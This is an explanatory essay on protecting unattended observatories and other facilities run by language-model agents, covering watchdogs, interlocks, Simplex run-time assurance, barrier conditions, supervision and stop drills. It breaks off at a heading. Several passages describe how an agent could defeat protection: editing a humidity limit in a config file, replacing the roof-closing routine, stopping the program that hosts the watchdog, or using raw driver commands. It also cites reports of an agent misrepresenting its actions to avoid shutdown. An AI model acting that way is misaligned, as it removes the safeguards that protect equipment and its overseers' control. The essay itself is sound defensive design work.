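Electrical engineers had a two-step check, called select-before-operate, long before agents existed. A control room first sends a message that selects a device, such as a circuit breaker, and then a separate message that operates it. IEC 61850, a communication standard for electrical substations, includes this method. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model* notes that nobody can move a switch on a protection device just by writing the desired position to it.

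Schneider Electric's *Control Models* explains that while one user has a device selected, no other user can operate it. The selection also expires. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) explains that in DNP3, another industrial protocol, the remote unit sets the time limit, the next request after "select" must be "operate", and each unit handles only one such sequence at a time. An ABB relay manual, *Line distance protection REL650 2.2 IEC*, gives "Object-not-selected" as the reply to a command that arrives too late.

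The expiry is worth copying, especially for an agent like StarWhisper's that retries failed calls. If a delayed "open dome" command arrived after its selection had lapsed, the dome would stay shut. The exclusive hold is also useful. Argonne's tool server has a weaker version, in which the program behind it runs one operation at a time and refuses a write during a scan. But it can't prevent a person or another program from moving the same motor by a different route, so Du and colleagues recommend a lock shared by all users of the instrument.

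Select-before-operate protects much less against an agent's own mistakes. A person who selects a breaker sees its name on the screen and may notice that it's the wrong one. An agent that has confused two outlets will probably select the wrong one and then operate it, because the same confusion affects both steps. The second step is an independent check only if something other than the agent performs it, such as a person or a fixed program that first checks the current readings.

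### Asking every time or asking once

The accelerator experiment suggests how much time it would take to have a person approve every command. The sweep had 30 points in each direction, or about 60 settings for each magnet device. At each point the script waited five seconds and then measured for about one, so each device took at least six minutes. If an operator needed ten seconds to approve each setting, the approvals would add ten minutes per device. The whole measurement lasted about an hour, long enough for up to 600 settings.

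Fatigue is probably a bigger problem than the delay. Hellert and colleagues don't report how carefully operators read what they approve, but few people would examine the 600th setting as closely as the first, and a wrong value would look much like the rest. Software is far better than a person at checking 600 numbers against a limit. The operator is more useful for judging whether the sweep should happen at all, which takes only one approval.

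A command that was safe when approved can be unsafe by the time it runs. At an observatory, an astronomer might approve a plan at dusk, and rain might start at two in the morning. Duke's token doesn't solve this, because it fixes the contents of a command but not the conditions in which it runs. The script that opens the dome is the same in dry weather and in rain, so a gate that relied on its earlier approval would let it run in both. So would a human-issued token valid for five openings. Conditions around an ion trap change less, so leaving them out of the token does little harm there.

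Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a particular device, change and set of conditions, and checking these again just before the command runs. For a telescope dome, for example, the astronomer would approve up to five openings while humidity stays below 60% and wind below 10 metres per second, the limits STELLA uses for reopening its roof. Software would read the sensors before each opening. It would wake the duty engineer only for a command the approval didn't cover, and the request would lapse if nobody answered within a few minutes.

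This seems the best arrangement for most unattended sites, because software handles most decisions and people make only the few that need judgement. It's less suitable for a new agent or newly installed equipment, when the staff don't yet know which limits they have forgotten to set. For the first few nights, it would make sense for staff to approve each movement of the dome and mount separately, with someone on site to watch. There would be few enough requests to read each one properly.

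Commands that protect the equipment need different treatment because approval takes time, and rain could enter an open observatory before an engineer approves closing the roof. Duke's gate also blocks every script when its simulator is unavailable. That is reasonable for an ion trap, where doing nothing is usually harmless, but at an observatory the same rule would block the command to close an open roof. If the roof can close safely with the telescope in any position, the gate should let that command through without approval.

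## Protection that does not depend on the agent

A gate that allows the command to close the roof doesn't help if the agent never sends it. Another program or device has to monitor the weather and close the roof, and it has to keep working when the agent is wrong, stuck or offline. Astra, the open-source software that Pedersen and colleagues wrote to run the SPECULOOS telescopes, has a watchdog that does this.

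Astra works through a schedule that people prepare in advance and does not use a language model. It is unrelated to GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model in AISI's tests. Astra's name is short for "Automated Survey observaTory Robotised with Alpaca", where Alpaca is a standard for sending commands to astronomical equipment over a network. The SPECULOOS team had a test version running on one telescope in December 2023, according to *SPECULOOS* (2025), well before OpenAI's model appeared.

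### A watchdog that can close but not open

The watchdog makes two checks. In the first, Astra reads a separate device every second, which reports only "safe" or "unsafe". Astra treats conditions as safe only when the device has reported "safe" without interruption for a set period, 15 minutes by default, so a single stray "safe" reading during a storm can't reopen the dome.

The second check compares individual measurements, such as wind, humidity and sky brightness, with limits the staff have set. Each limit has its own waiting period. One measurement is the sky temperature minus the air temperature. An infrared sensor reads a clear sky as much colder than the air, and cloud brings the difference closer to zero.

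If either check fails, the watchdog closes the observatory immediately, but it can't reopen it. The dome opens only when the schedule reaches an action that needs it open and every waiting period has passed. A faulty watchdog might therefore lose a clear night of observing, but it wouldn't open the dome in the rain.

Even a watchdog that checks conditions every second has to allow for the time a dome takes to close. McDonald Observatory's *Telescope Safety* gives a worst-case closing time of 13 to 17 minutes for one dome in Texas. A watchdog for that dome would need at least 17 minutes' warning of rain, which a humidity limit alone might not provide.

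A safety monitor can stop a dome from closing. *Safety monitor bug Nexdome won't close*, a user's bug report for another observatory program, NINA, describes a shutter that stuttered and stayed open while the safety monitor repeated its closing message. When the user disconnected the monitor and pressed "close" once, the shutter closed. After a first attempt at a fix, the shutter no longer stuttered but didn't close at all. This is only one person's report, but it is a good reason to test a safety monitor with the real motor.

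### When closing is the wrong response

Astra also responds to equipment faults, and the response depends on which device has failed.

| Faulty device | What the watchdog does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, filter wheel or focuser | Closes the dome | The telescope can still park and the dome still works. |
| Telescope, but not the dome | Closes only if the staff have enabled this for that dome | A moving roof could hit a telescope that failed to park. |
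| Dome | Doesn't try to close it, and logs the fault for a person | The dome may not carry out another command correctly. |

The right watchdog setting for a telescope fault depends on the building. If the roof clears the telescope in any position, as at STELLA, the staff should let the watchdog close the roof. If the roof is low enough to hit the telescope, they have to choose between risking a collision and risking rain damage before they know whether it will be raining when the telescope fails.

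Leaving the roof open may create a further problem. Pedersen and colleagues explain that a device fault moves the watchdog from its normal weather loop to a separate routine. Judging by this description, if the telescope fails on a dry evening and the staff haven't enabled closing, rain at midnight wouldn't close the roof either. Anyone who installs Astra under a low roof should test this sequence.

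A dome fault leaves the equipment exposed until somebody responds. A separate service checks Astra every ten minutes and emails the SPECULOOS team if it finds an error, but the email doesn't close the shutter. Rubin Observatory's *ATDome Shutter Fails to Close* tells staff at a smaller telescope in Chile to climb to the dome and press a button at the top of the stairs when the software can't close the shutter. If that fails, they use a switch in a box that rotates with the dome. A site with nobody nearby needs a second way to close the dome that works without a person and doesn't depend on the part that failed.

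### What Astra's record shows

Astra began regular work in January 2024 on three telescopes, one each in Chile, Mexico and Switzerland. A fourth followed in March 2025 and two more in February 2026. By July 2026, Astra had run for nearly ten telescope-years in total. Pedersen and colleagues report that no schedule stopped because of a fault in Astra itself, and they attribute the interruptions mainly to failed instruments and problems with the sites' infrastructure.

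No failures in ten telescope-years is a good record for a small project, but the true rate could still be as high as about one failure per telescope every three years, at 95% confidence. The developers also decided themselves which faults were Astra's.

A stopped schedule is also different from a failure of protection. If the dome closed three minutes late and rain reached the mirror, the schedule might still carry on the next evening. Pedersen and colleagues don't say how often the watchdog closed a dome, how long closing took, or whether water ever got in. They did test the watchdog by sending bad-weather alerts during an observing sequence, with simulated equipment but the same code that runs at the telescopes. Tong and colleagues report less testing of the safety layers at the Ganyu solar telescope.

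The record says little about how the watchdog would cope with a language-model agent. Astra's schedule allows ten types of action in a fixed format, and nothing in it looks for another way to open the dome. An agent with a login on the same computer could find several:

- The closing limits are in an ordinary configuration file, so changing a humidity limit from 80% to 100% would in effect remove it.
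- A site can replace Astra's routine for closing the observatory with its own code, and an agent that can write to that folder could replace it too.
- The watchdog runs inside Astra's main program, so stopping the program stops the watchdog.

Pedersen and colleagues run each device in a separate process, so a frozen camera can't block the watchdog. That is sensible protection against faulty equipment, but it doesn't restrict a program with the same permissions as Astra.

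An agent could cause this kind of damage unintentionally. Suppose an astronomer asks it why observations keep stopping. It reads the logs, finds that humidity is slightly above the limit every evening, and raises the limit. Observations then run without interruption until rain damages the equipment.

An agent may also be able to get around the checks through the equipment's drivers (the programs that translate commands for each device). ASCOM's *ISafetyMonitorV3 Interface*, from the group that maintains Alpaca, warns that raw commands can change how a device operates without its driver registering the change. It recommends named functions instead, because the driver can then handle conflicts between commands. INDI, which maintains a rival standard, offers a safety monitor that combines several devices, reports the worst reading and has an emergency override switch. Staff should make sure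 the agent can't use raw commands or the override.

### Protection outside the main computer

A watchdog in separate electronics keeps working when the main computer crashes. The robotic telescopes in *The Taiwanese-American Occultation Survey* (2008) each have a small module that normally receives a signal every second. If the signal stops, the module's relays cut power to the telescope and close the lid.

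The watchdog signal shows only that the control system is running. An agent could send bad commands all night while the signal continued normally. The watchdog acts only when the signal stops, so the facility needs something else to limit what a working agent can do.

Interlocks provide some of those limits. *Las Cumbres Observatory Global Telescope Network* (Brown, Baliber and colleagues, 2013) describes four limits on each telescope's movement. Software sets the first, and a position sensor sets the second. At the third, a switch cuts the electricity, and at the fourth, the telescope meets a solid stop. The system can recover automatically only from the first two, so an agent that kept retrying a bad movement could not try again once it reached the third.

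The brakes on the larger Las Cumbres telescopes work similarly. Electricity and air pressure keep them released, so they engage if either is lost, without a program having to detect the failure or send a command.

The 1-metre telescopes also have a separate safety controller from the German company Pilz. It monitors speeds and doors and makes sure the two halves of the dome's shutter move in the right order. According to New Equipment Digest's *Observatory Teams With Automation Tech Provider for Safety's Sake* (2023), opening the dome's entry door stops the machinery. This protects visiting engineers from a telescope that moves without warning.

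A severe fault at an observatory can trigger an emergency stop, which prevents all further movement until someone on site has investigated. This is the right response when a person is inside the dome. But the stop applies to the dome as well as the telescope, so it could leave the dome open when rain is approaching and the site is empty. An unattended facility should have separate commands for stopping movement and protecting the equipment.

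Jon De Vera, an engineer at Las Cumbres, told New Equipment Digest that he could count on one hand the safety system's failures in more than ten years. The article reads partly as an advertisement for Pilz, but De Vera does explain what caused the failures. In one kind, water got in and connected a high-voltage line to the safety controller's circuits. A leaking dome could therefore disable a device that helps protect the telescope.

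Some larger observatories have made this separation a design rule. *The Infrared Imaging Spectrograph (IRIS) for TMT* (2021) describes an instrument for the planned Thirty Meter Telescope, where software isn't allowed to be the primary protection against any hazard. A separate controller triggers the interlocks, and the instrument's software can only read that controller's state. *The Maunakea Spectroscopic Explorer Book 2018* (2018) describes a planned telescope safety system with its own controller, sensors and wiring.

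The read-only link would work well with an agent. The agent could tell an astronomer that an interlock had stopped the instrument's rotator, but it would have no command to release the interlock.

SPECULOOS gives its software more freedom. Its version of Astra automatically clears certain error states in the telescope mount before opening the observatory, which previously required a person. This probably saves many observing nights, and these errors are not the same as a tripped interlock. But an agent that could call this routine at any time might clear an error that somebody needed to investigate.

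### Handing control to a simpler controller

Interlocks mostly stop equipment, but some hazards require it to keep moving. According to *Software design for the control system for Small-Size Telescopes* (2015), the SST-1M gamma-ray telescope has a second controller that parks it if the main controller fails or loses contact with the control room. If every position sensor has failed too, the second controller can find the parking position with electrical switches at the ends of the telescope's travel. *The SST-1M imaging atmospheric Cherenkov telescope for gamma-ray astrophysics* (2024) adds strong wind and power failure to the emergencies that this controller handles.

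Run-time assurance extends the idea to a main controller that still works but is about to cause harm. A monitor tracks the equipment's state and the controller's commands, and a backup changes or replaces any command that would make the system unsafe.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a case from May 2016 in which the main controller was a person. An F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

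The system only needed to predict a collision and have a manoeuvre that would prevent it, whatever was wrong with the pilot. This is why run-time assurance appeals to people who work with language models, whose behaviour nobody can fully verify in advance.

Simplex is the best-known version. *GURU* (2026), which applies the design to a system of several AI agents, credits it to Lui Sha (2001). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its parts as a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update control software while it was running.

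The monitor has to act before the system breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop in time. They define a safe state as one from which the controller can keep the system within its limits from then on.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a switching rule that lets the complex controller act for one more interval only if the safety controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. Suppose a roof takes 100 seconds to close and the monitor checks every 10 seconds. The agent may leave the roof open only while rain is at least 110 seconds away. For a dome that takes 17 minutes to close, the monitor must take over when rain is still 1,030 seconds away.

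The guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safety controller work correctly. In the original design, engineers verify both in advance, which is feasible because both are much simpler than the main controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes part of this work by checking the safety controller's behaviour while the system runs, so the safety controller can be something hard to verify, such as a neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions among groups of F-16s even though the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands. For a dome, whose safety controller only has to park the telescope and close the roof, the original design seems simpler and easier to trust.

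Researchers have begun to propose Simplex for language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) would use it to cover behaviour that earlier testing missed. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting Simplex to language models an open question, because the failures it considers come from bad reasoning and ignored protocols rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors.

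That objection is weaker where the danger is physical, because a monitor that tracks a telescope's angle works the same way whether a bad command came from faulty reasoning or a broken wire. It is stronger for mistakes such as photographing the wrong galaxy, which never bring the telescope near a limit.

Separating the agent from the safety check doesn't by itself provide the Simplex guarantee. *ADMITBench* (2026) tests language models that advise industrial plants and uses an independent program to judge each proposal, but it states that this check doesn't provide the formal guarantees of a verified run-time system. JW-ASTClaw's fallback chain is not Simplex either, because the old rules take over only when the models stop responding.

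### Slowing down before the limit

A backup that takes full control can interrupt useful work. A barrier condition is gentler because it limits how fast the system may approach danger. Engineers choose a quantity h that is zero or more when the system is safe, then require

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the system may use up its remaining margin. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses this form and states the result that matters here. If h starts at zero or more and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative.

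For example, a telescope might have to stay at least 30 degrees from the Sun. If θ is its distance from the Sun in degrees, then h = θ − 30. With α = 0.1 per second, the telescope can approach the Sun at no more than 0.1 × (θ − 30) degrees per second.

| Distance from the Sun | Remaining margin h | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 50° | 20° | 2° per second |
| 40° | 10° | 1° per second |
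| 35° | 5° | 0.5° per second |
| 31° | 1° | 0.1° per second |
| 30° | 0° | None |

If the telescope starts 50 degrees from the Sun and always approaches at the fastest permitted speed, its margin after t seconds is 20e^(−0.1t) degrees. It is about 37 degrees from the Sun after 10 seconds and 31 degrees after 30 seconds, and it never gets closer than 30 degrees.

A program between the agent and the mount can enforce this by choosing the permitted speed closest to the one the agent requested. If the mount is pointing 35 degrees from the Sun and the agent requests 2 degrees per second towards it, the program allows 0.5 degrees per second. If the agent requests a move away from the Sun, the program changes nothing.

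Sun protection has to cover a telescope's whole movement as well as its destination, because a telescope could start 50 degrees east of the Sun and finish 50 degrees west of it, with the Sun directly in its path. The Submillimeter Array in Hawaii routes its antennas around the Sun. Its avoidance zone, typically 25 degrees in radius, also applies when an antenna is under hand control, according to *The Digital Motion Control System for the Submillimeter Array Antennas* (2013).

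The right angular distance from the Sun depends on the equipment. The small telescopes in *Simons Observatory* (2024) stay 41 degrees away. *Design and Forecasts for a Rubin Twilight Program* (2026) sets a fixed safety requirement of at least 90 degrees at the start, middle and end of each exposure.

A stopped telescope can still end up pointing too close to the Sun, because the Sun crosses the sky at up to 15 degrees an hour. A telescope that loses power while pointing 35 degrees from the Sun could be inside the 30-degree zone 20 minutes later. At the 30-degree limit, the barrier condition makes the mount move away at least as fast as the Sun approaches.

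The Simons Observatory scheduler accepts an observation only if every part of the planned scan will stay clear of the Sun for the length of the observation plus 30 minutes. The extra 30 minutes give on-site staff time to move the telescope by hand if all the automatic protection fails. A site whose nearest engineer is two hours away would need a much longer margin.

### What the guarantee assumes

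The barrier result is proved for a mathematical model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee becomes invalid when the real system, here a telescope, differs significantly from that model.

The program's 30-degree limit depends on an accurate position sensor. If the sensor reads 5 degrees too far from the Sun, the program will let the telescope come within 25 degrees. The staff can allow for a known error of this size by raising the limit to 35 degrees, but this doesn't help if the sensor is stuck on one value.

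The model needs the Sun's correct position, which software usually calculates from the time and the site's coordinates. If the clock is an hour wrong, the calculated position can be off by up to 15 degrees, so a telescope at the 30-degree limit might be only 15 degrees from the Sun.

The mount also has to brake hard enough. In the example, a telescope that approaches at the fastest permitted speed has to slow down by 0.2 degrees per second every second when it is 50 degrees from the Sun. Suppose its motors can manage only 0.05. From 2 degrees per second, it needs

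v² / 2a = 2² / (2 × 0.05) = 40 degrees

to stop, where v is the speed and a the braking rate. It would come to rest 10 degrees from the Sun, although its speed was within the limit when it started.

A better condition, h = θ − 30 − v²/2a, includes the braking distance. At 50 degrees, this telescope could then move towards the Sun at no more than about 1.4 degrees per second. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard introduction to the method, covers both motor limits and systems like this one, in which a command changes the speed gradually.

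The Sun is an unusually easy hazard to guard against because its position is predictable for years ahead. Rain is much harder, because an engineer could define h as the time until rain minus the time the roof needs to close, but the time until rain is only a forecast. For domes, early closing limits and long waits before reopening are probably more reliable than a barrier condition based on uncertain weather data.

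### Layers that fail together

Since every safeguard has some weakness, facilities use several. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer, however well built, can make a language-model agent safe. Part of its evidence is a benchmark in which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. That result shows that the agents need restraining, but not how many layers are needed. A better argument for several layers is that they cover different hazards. For example, the barrier that keeps a telescope from pointing at the Sun does not protect it from rain.

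Several layers can also protect against the same hazard. Suppose a command gate misses one dangerous command in 10, a watchdog misses one in 100, and an interlock misses one in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same command is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that one fault disables all three layers at once, and that the chance of this is 1 in 1,000. The total becomes

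0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00101,

or about 1 in 1,000. The protection is roughly 100 times worse, even though each layer works as well as before whenever the shared fault is absent.

Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault. Adding a fourth layer that catches nine in ten of the remaining commands, but has the same weakness, would reduce the total risk by less than 1%. Halving the chance of the shared fault would nearly halve the total risk. An operator with money for one improvement should usually look for what the layers have in common before buying another.

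| Shared part | What can go wrong | How to separate the layers |
|---|---|---|
| One weather sensor | The gate and the watchdog both receive a false "dry" reading. | Add a sensor of another type and compare it with a neighbour's weather station. |
| One configuration file | A wrong limit affects every program that reads the file. | Store the interlock's limit in a separate controller. |
| One computer | A crash stops the gate and the watchdog together. | Use an electronic watchdog that closes the roof when its signal stops. |
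| One power supply | The telescope, mirror covers and shutter all stop. | Give the roof a battery and use brakes that apply when power fails. |
| One clock | The scheduler and the Sun barrier use the same wrong position. | Add a light sensor or an independent clock. |

Las Cumbres already does some of this. Its staff compare their weather readings with those from neighbouring telescopes, and its safety system closes every enclosure if the weather station stops sending its regular signal. Power is harder to separate completely. Rubin Observatory's *MTDome Shutter Emergency Shutdown* covers the failure of both the mains and the backup generators, which leaves staff unable to move the telescope, close its mirror covers, turn the dome or close its shutter.

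Identical backups are especially likely to fail together. *GURU* notes that the main concern about such shared failures in nuclear plants is a software fault repeated in every copy of a program, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same case for learned systems and recommends different methods or types of sensor. A language model that reviews its own commands is similar to an identical backup, and such reviews made little difference in the *OperAItor* tests.

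A small observatory can separate its layers of protection cheaply. *Commissioning and Performance of the Trinity Demonstrator* (2025) describes a telescope whose observing program stops when the Sun or Moon reaches an unsafe height, the weather turns bad or the network fails. A second program, on another computer, calculates the time of sunrise and shuts the camera down whatever state it is in. As a last protection, the power supplies can't deliver enough current to damage the camera's electronics, even if both programs use the same wrong time.

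At the Submillimeter Array, operators can change the size of the Sun-avoidance zone without restarting the system, and the check switches off automatically when an identification signal indicates that an antenna is indoors or on its transporter. Both features are useful, but an antenna under an open sky could lose this protection if an agent could change the stored size or if the identification signal were wrong.

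A configuration file that the agent can edit is worse than an unreliable sensor. A sensor usually fails for reasons unrelated to the agent's plans, but an agent is most likely to change a limit when that limit is blocking its work, which is when the limit is needed. The figure of 1 in 1,000 might be reasonable for a sensor with a long service record, but nobody has comparable data for an agent with permission to edit its own limits. The staff don't need such data if they make the file read-only for the agent's account and keep the final interlock's settings on a controller that the agent can't reach.

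## Supervising and stopping a facility with nobody on site

Even with limits that an agent can't edit, a person still has to deal with some faults. For example, when a dome fails, Astra's watchdog doesn't try to close it, so an open dome stays open until somebody responds. How much that person can do depends on their role and on how quickly the damage happens.

### Approving, watching and being on call

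A person who approves an action before it happens is "in the loop". Operators at the Advanced Light Source do this before an agent moves the accelerator's magnets. A person who watches the agent and can step in is "on the loop". Staff at the Japanese chemical plant did this while a learned controller moved their valves. An unattended site often has only a duty engineer, who may be asleep until an alarm sounds.

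The roles differ most when the person doesn't respond.

| Role | If the person doesn't respond | Works well for | Works badly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | The agent waits | Opening the roof | Closing the roof as rain arrives |
| Watcher | The agent carries on | Slow processes with a clear display | Long, uneventful nights |
| Duty engineer | The automatic safeguards act alone | Repairs and restarts | Anything that does damage within minutes |

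One facility can use different roles for different commands. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, recommends that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval. This is sensible because an agent that misjudges an action will probably also misjudge whether it needs approval.

### Twenty-five minutes with an open roof

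A person faces the same time limit as an agent, but has to receive an alert and work out what is wrong before acting:

t_detect + t_notify + t_understand + t_act < t_harm.

Suppose another observatory checks for faults every ten minutes, as the SPECULOOS team's alert service does. Suppose also that the observatory's automatic rain protection has failed and its duty engineer is at home.

| Step | Minutes |
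|---|---|
| The service makes its next check | 0 to 10 |
| The engineer notices the alert | 2 |
| The engineer logs in and finds the fault | 8 |
| The engineer decides what to do and sends the command | 3 |
| The roof closes | 2 |
| **Total** | **15 to 25** |

If the fault is equally likely at any point between two checks, the average is 20 minutes. Rain over an open roof reaches the mirror within seconds, so the engineer would be far too late in every case.

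Checking every minute would cut the longest response from 25 minutes to 16, and continuous monitoring would cut it only to 15, because the engineer spends most of the remaining time waking up, logging in and understanding the problem. A forecast that gave 30 minutes' notice would leave the engineer 5 minutes to spare. But longer-range forecasts are usually less certain, so the engineer would often get up for false alarms.

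The ten-minute interval is reasonable at SPECULOOS, where the watchdog handles the weather and the email is mainly for requesting repairs. Pedersen and colleagues don't say what the service does when Astra doesn't respond. Anyone who copies the arrangement should also make a lack of response trigger an alert, since a site without power or a network connection can't send an error report.

### How well people watch automation that rarely fails

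Someone already watching the screen avoids most of that delay if they notice the problem. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warn in December 2025 guidance that people who rely on AI may miss safety information and lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The guidance cites no studies for this, but psychologists have studied the attention problem since the 1940s.

Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people do several flight-simulator tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. People missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They did much better when monitoring was their only task.

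These laboratory tasks had several failures in a session. A good observatory might go months without a failure, so its staff would get less practice than the volunteers did. But experienced staff already know what normal operation looks like, which the volunteers had to learn.

There is much less evidence about people who supervise language-model agents. The operators at Duke repeatedly noticed that their agent had stopped too early, but they were experts working closely with it on one problem. At AI companies, people may not be reading most of what agents do. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

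Some mistakes also go unnoticed for a long time. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, Anthropic said that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police and that nobody noticed for 72 days. A false tip is harder to spot than an open roof, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly an engineer would notice a physical fault.

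False alarms make supervision harder. Suppose an agent sends 200 commands a night, one of which is dangerous, and a monitoring program flags 95% of dangerous commands and 5% of safe ones. The expected number of alarms is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 199 ≈ 10.9,

of which only about 9% are real. An engineer who gets up eleven times a night for one real problem will soon start approving requests half asleep. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real ones, and this example shows why. If the program flagged only 0.5% of safe commands, there would be about two alarms a night and roughly half would be real.

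Staff also need to practise manual operation. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The survey doesn't show that automation caused this, but it suggests that switching to manual is a weaker backup than it sounds. An observatory can test its own staff fairly easily by having them close the roof by hand a few times a year.

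### When to keep a person in the loop

The strongest case for removing people from a fast control loop is that they can't act in time. The F-16 pilot who lost consciousness couldn't have approved the automatic recovery, so a system that waited for him would have let the aircraft crash. Removing the person makes sense if sensors can detect the hazard reliably and the automatic response does little harm when it isn't needed. Closing STELLA's roof meets both conditions, and a false alarm loses only observing time.

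People can notice problems that no rule covers. An engineer who reads a plan may know that a technician is due in the dome that evening, or that the roof motor sounded odd last week. Requiring a person's approval makes sense when a delay would do little harm and a mistake would be hard to undo, such as before the roof first opens after a repair. That person needs enough time, the authority to refuse, and information from sources other than the agent, so that they can check the agent's account of what it is doing.

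Some hazards, such as a telescope stuck under a low roof as rain approaches, meet neither set of conditions. Choosing another kind of supervision won't fix this, so the operator has to change the building so the roof clears the telescope, or keep someone on site when the weather is unsettled.

### When contact is lost

An agent that runs on a remote computer can lose its connection to the site without causing much trouble. Astra, for example, keeps its schedule at the observatory, and neither the schedule nor the watchdog needs the internet, so observations can continue if the connection fails. Astra can then correct the telescope's pointing with a local star catalogue instead of an online one.

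Losing the duty engineer's connection is more serious if the operator relies on the engineer to catch certain problems. In that case, the site could continue routine observations but block any action that requires an available person, such as opening the roof after a fault.

Permissions that expire can enforce this. Suppose the agent may keep the roof open for two minutes at a time, and a program at the control centre renews the permission every 30 seconds after checking that the engineer can still reach the site. When renewals stop, the permission runs out and the local controller closes the roof. With a roof that takes 100 seconds to close, the longest time from lost contact to a closed roof is

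120 + 100 = 220 seconds.

That is quick enough to respond to lost supervision but not to rain, which needs a separate rule. The agent must not be able to renew its own permission.

ASD recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, and time limits on any authority that one agent passes to another. At a facility with machinery, expiry alone isn't enough, because it stops an agent from sending new commands but doesn't close a roof that is already open. The controller has to close the roof when the credentials expire.

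A regular signal whose absence triggers the safe state, like the one that the Taiwanese-American survey's telescopes use, is a simpler version of the same idea. The staff have to choose how many missed signals should trigger it. If the control centre sends a signal every ten seconds, a ten-hour night has 3,600 of them. Suppose the network loses 1% at random:

| Close the roof after | Unnecessary triggers | Extra delay |
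|---|---|---|
| 1 missed signal | About 36 a night | None |
| 2 in a row | About one every three nights | 10 seconds |
| 3 in a row | About one every 280 nights | 20 seconds |

Waiting for three lost signals is clearly worth 20 seconds here. Real networks tend to lose several signals together, so unnecessary closures would be more common than the table shows. The staff should check the site's own network records before choosing a number.

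Local control also has to take priority over remote commands. If the local controller detects rain, a remote "open" command shouldn't reach the motor. A visiting engineer needs a switch that blocks all remote movement, because the agent and colleagues at the control centre might not know that someone is standing beside the telescope. In the Booz Allen tests, a local-control setting of this kind stopped a model from starting a motor remotely.

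The switch creates a hazard if the engineer forgets to turn it back. If the switch also disables automatic closing, the observatory will have no rain protection after the engineer leaves. One solution is to put the final reset outside the dome door and have the alert service report any switch still in local mode after the door has closed.

### Stopping without causing damage

A "stop" button may stop the agent from sending commands, freeze all movement, or put the facility into a safe state. An emergency stop freezes all movement, which can leave the roof of an unattended observatory half open. If the telescope has stopped beneath a low roof, sending a second command to close the roof may be dangerous. Cutting the power is no better, because it also stops the camera's cooling.

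A controlled stop at an observatory would usually go in this order:

1. A program outside the agent withdraws its access and deletes any commands still waiting to run.
2. The local controller finishes or reverses a movement that can't safely stop halfway.
3. The controller parks the telescope and closes the roof.
4. The camera warms up at the rate its manufacturer allows.
5. The controller switches off equipment that nobody needs, but leaves the weather sensors and network on.

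Plans for power cuts need to allow time for a cooled camera to warm up slowly. If a camera at −60°C can safely warm by no more than 5°C a minute, it needs at least 16 minutes to reach 20°C. A backup battery that lasts 10 minutes would run long enough to close the roof but not to warm the camera safely.

Deleting queued commands is easy to overlook. If an agent sends "open dome" a minute before losing its access, and that command is still waiting for a slow movement to finish, the command will run after the agent has stopped.

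Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion article, proposes a "stand-down drill". Staff tell the agent to stop, then check that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The article recommends testing teams of agents together, because separate tests can miss what they do in combination. The drill is useful because it tests the agent's access as well as whether it follows the order. ASD warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown, so its own report that it has stopped isn't good evidence.

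At an observatory, the drill should start in the middle of a task, with the roof open, the camera cold and the telescope away from its parking position. A drill that begins with everything parked would show that the agent can stop, but wouldn't test whether the equipment can be shut down during operation. Someone should be on site the first time.

### Why restarting needs its own decision

An observatory roof can reopen automatically after rain, because the sensors that detected the rain can also show that it has ended. But if the roof motor has a damaged cable and trips its circuit breaker, resetting the breaker makes everything look normal until the motor starts again. An agent told to finish observing a list of galaxies might reset the breaker several times and damage the motor further.

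Pedersen and colleagues report that Astra can resume by itself after bad weather, but the whole schedule stops if an action fails with an error that the software doesn't handle. An operator then has to re-enable both the watchdog and the switch that permits robotic operation. The building-cooling trials had a similar manual switch. JW-ASTClaw returns to the remote model after one successful call, which suits recovery from a brief network failure better than recovery from bad decisions by the model.

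The agent shouldn't have the command that permits a restart. An engineer should give permission only after learning what caused the stop and checking that the watchdog and the stop mechanism still work. The agent also needs fresh readings, because its conversation history may still show the roof open and the telescope pointing at a galaxy after the controller has closed the roof and parked the telescope. Without fresh readings, the agent's first command could be wrong even though the fault is gone.

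### The December 2025 guidance

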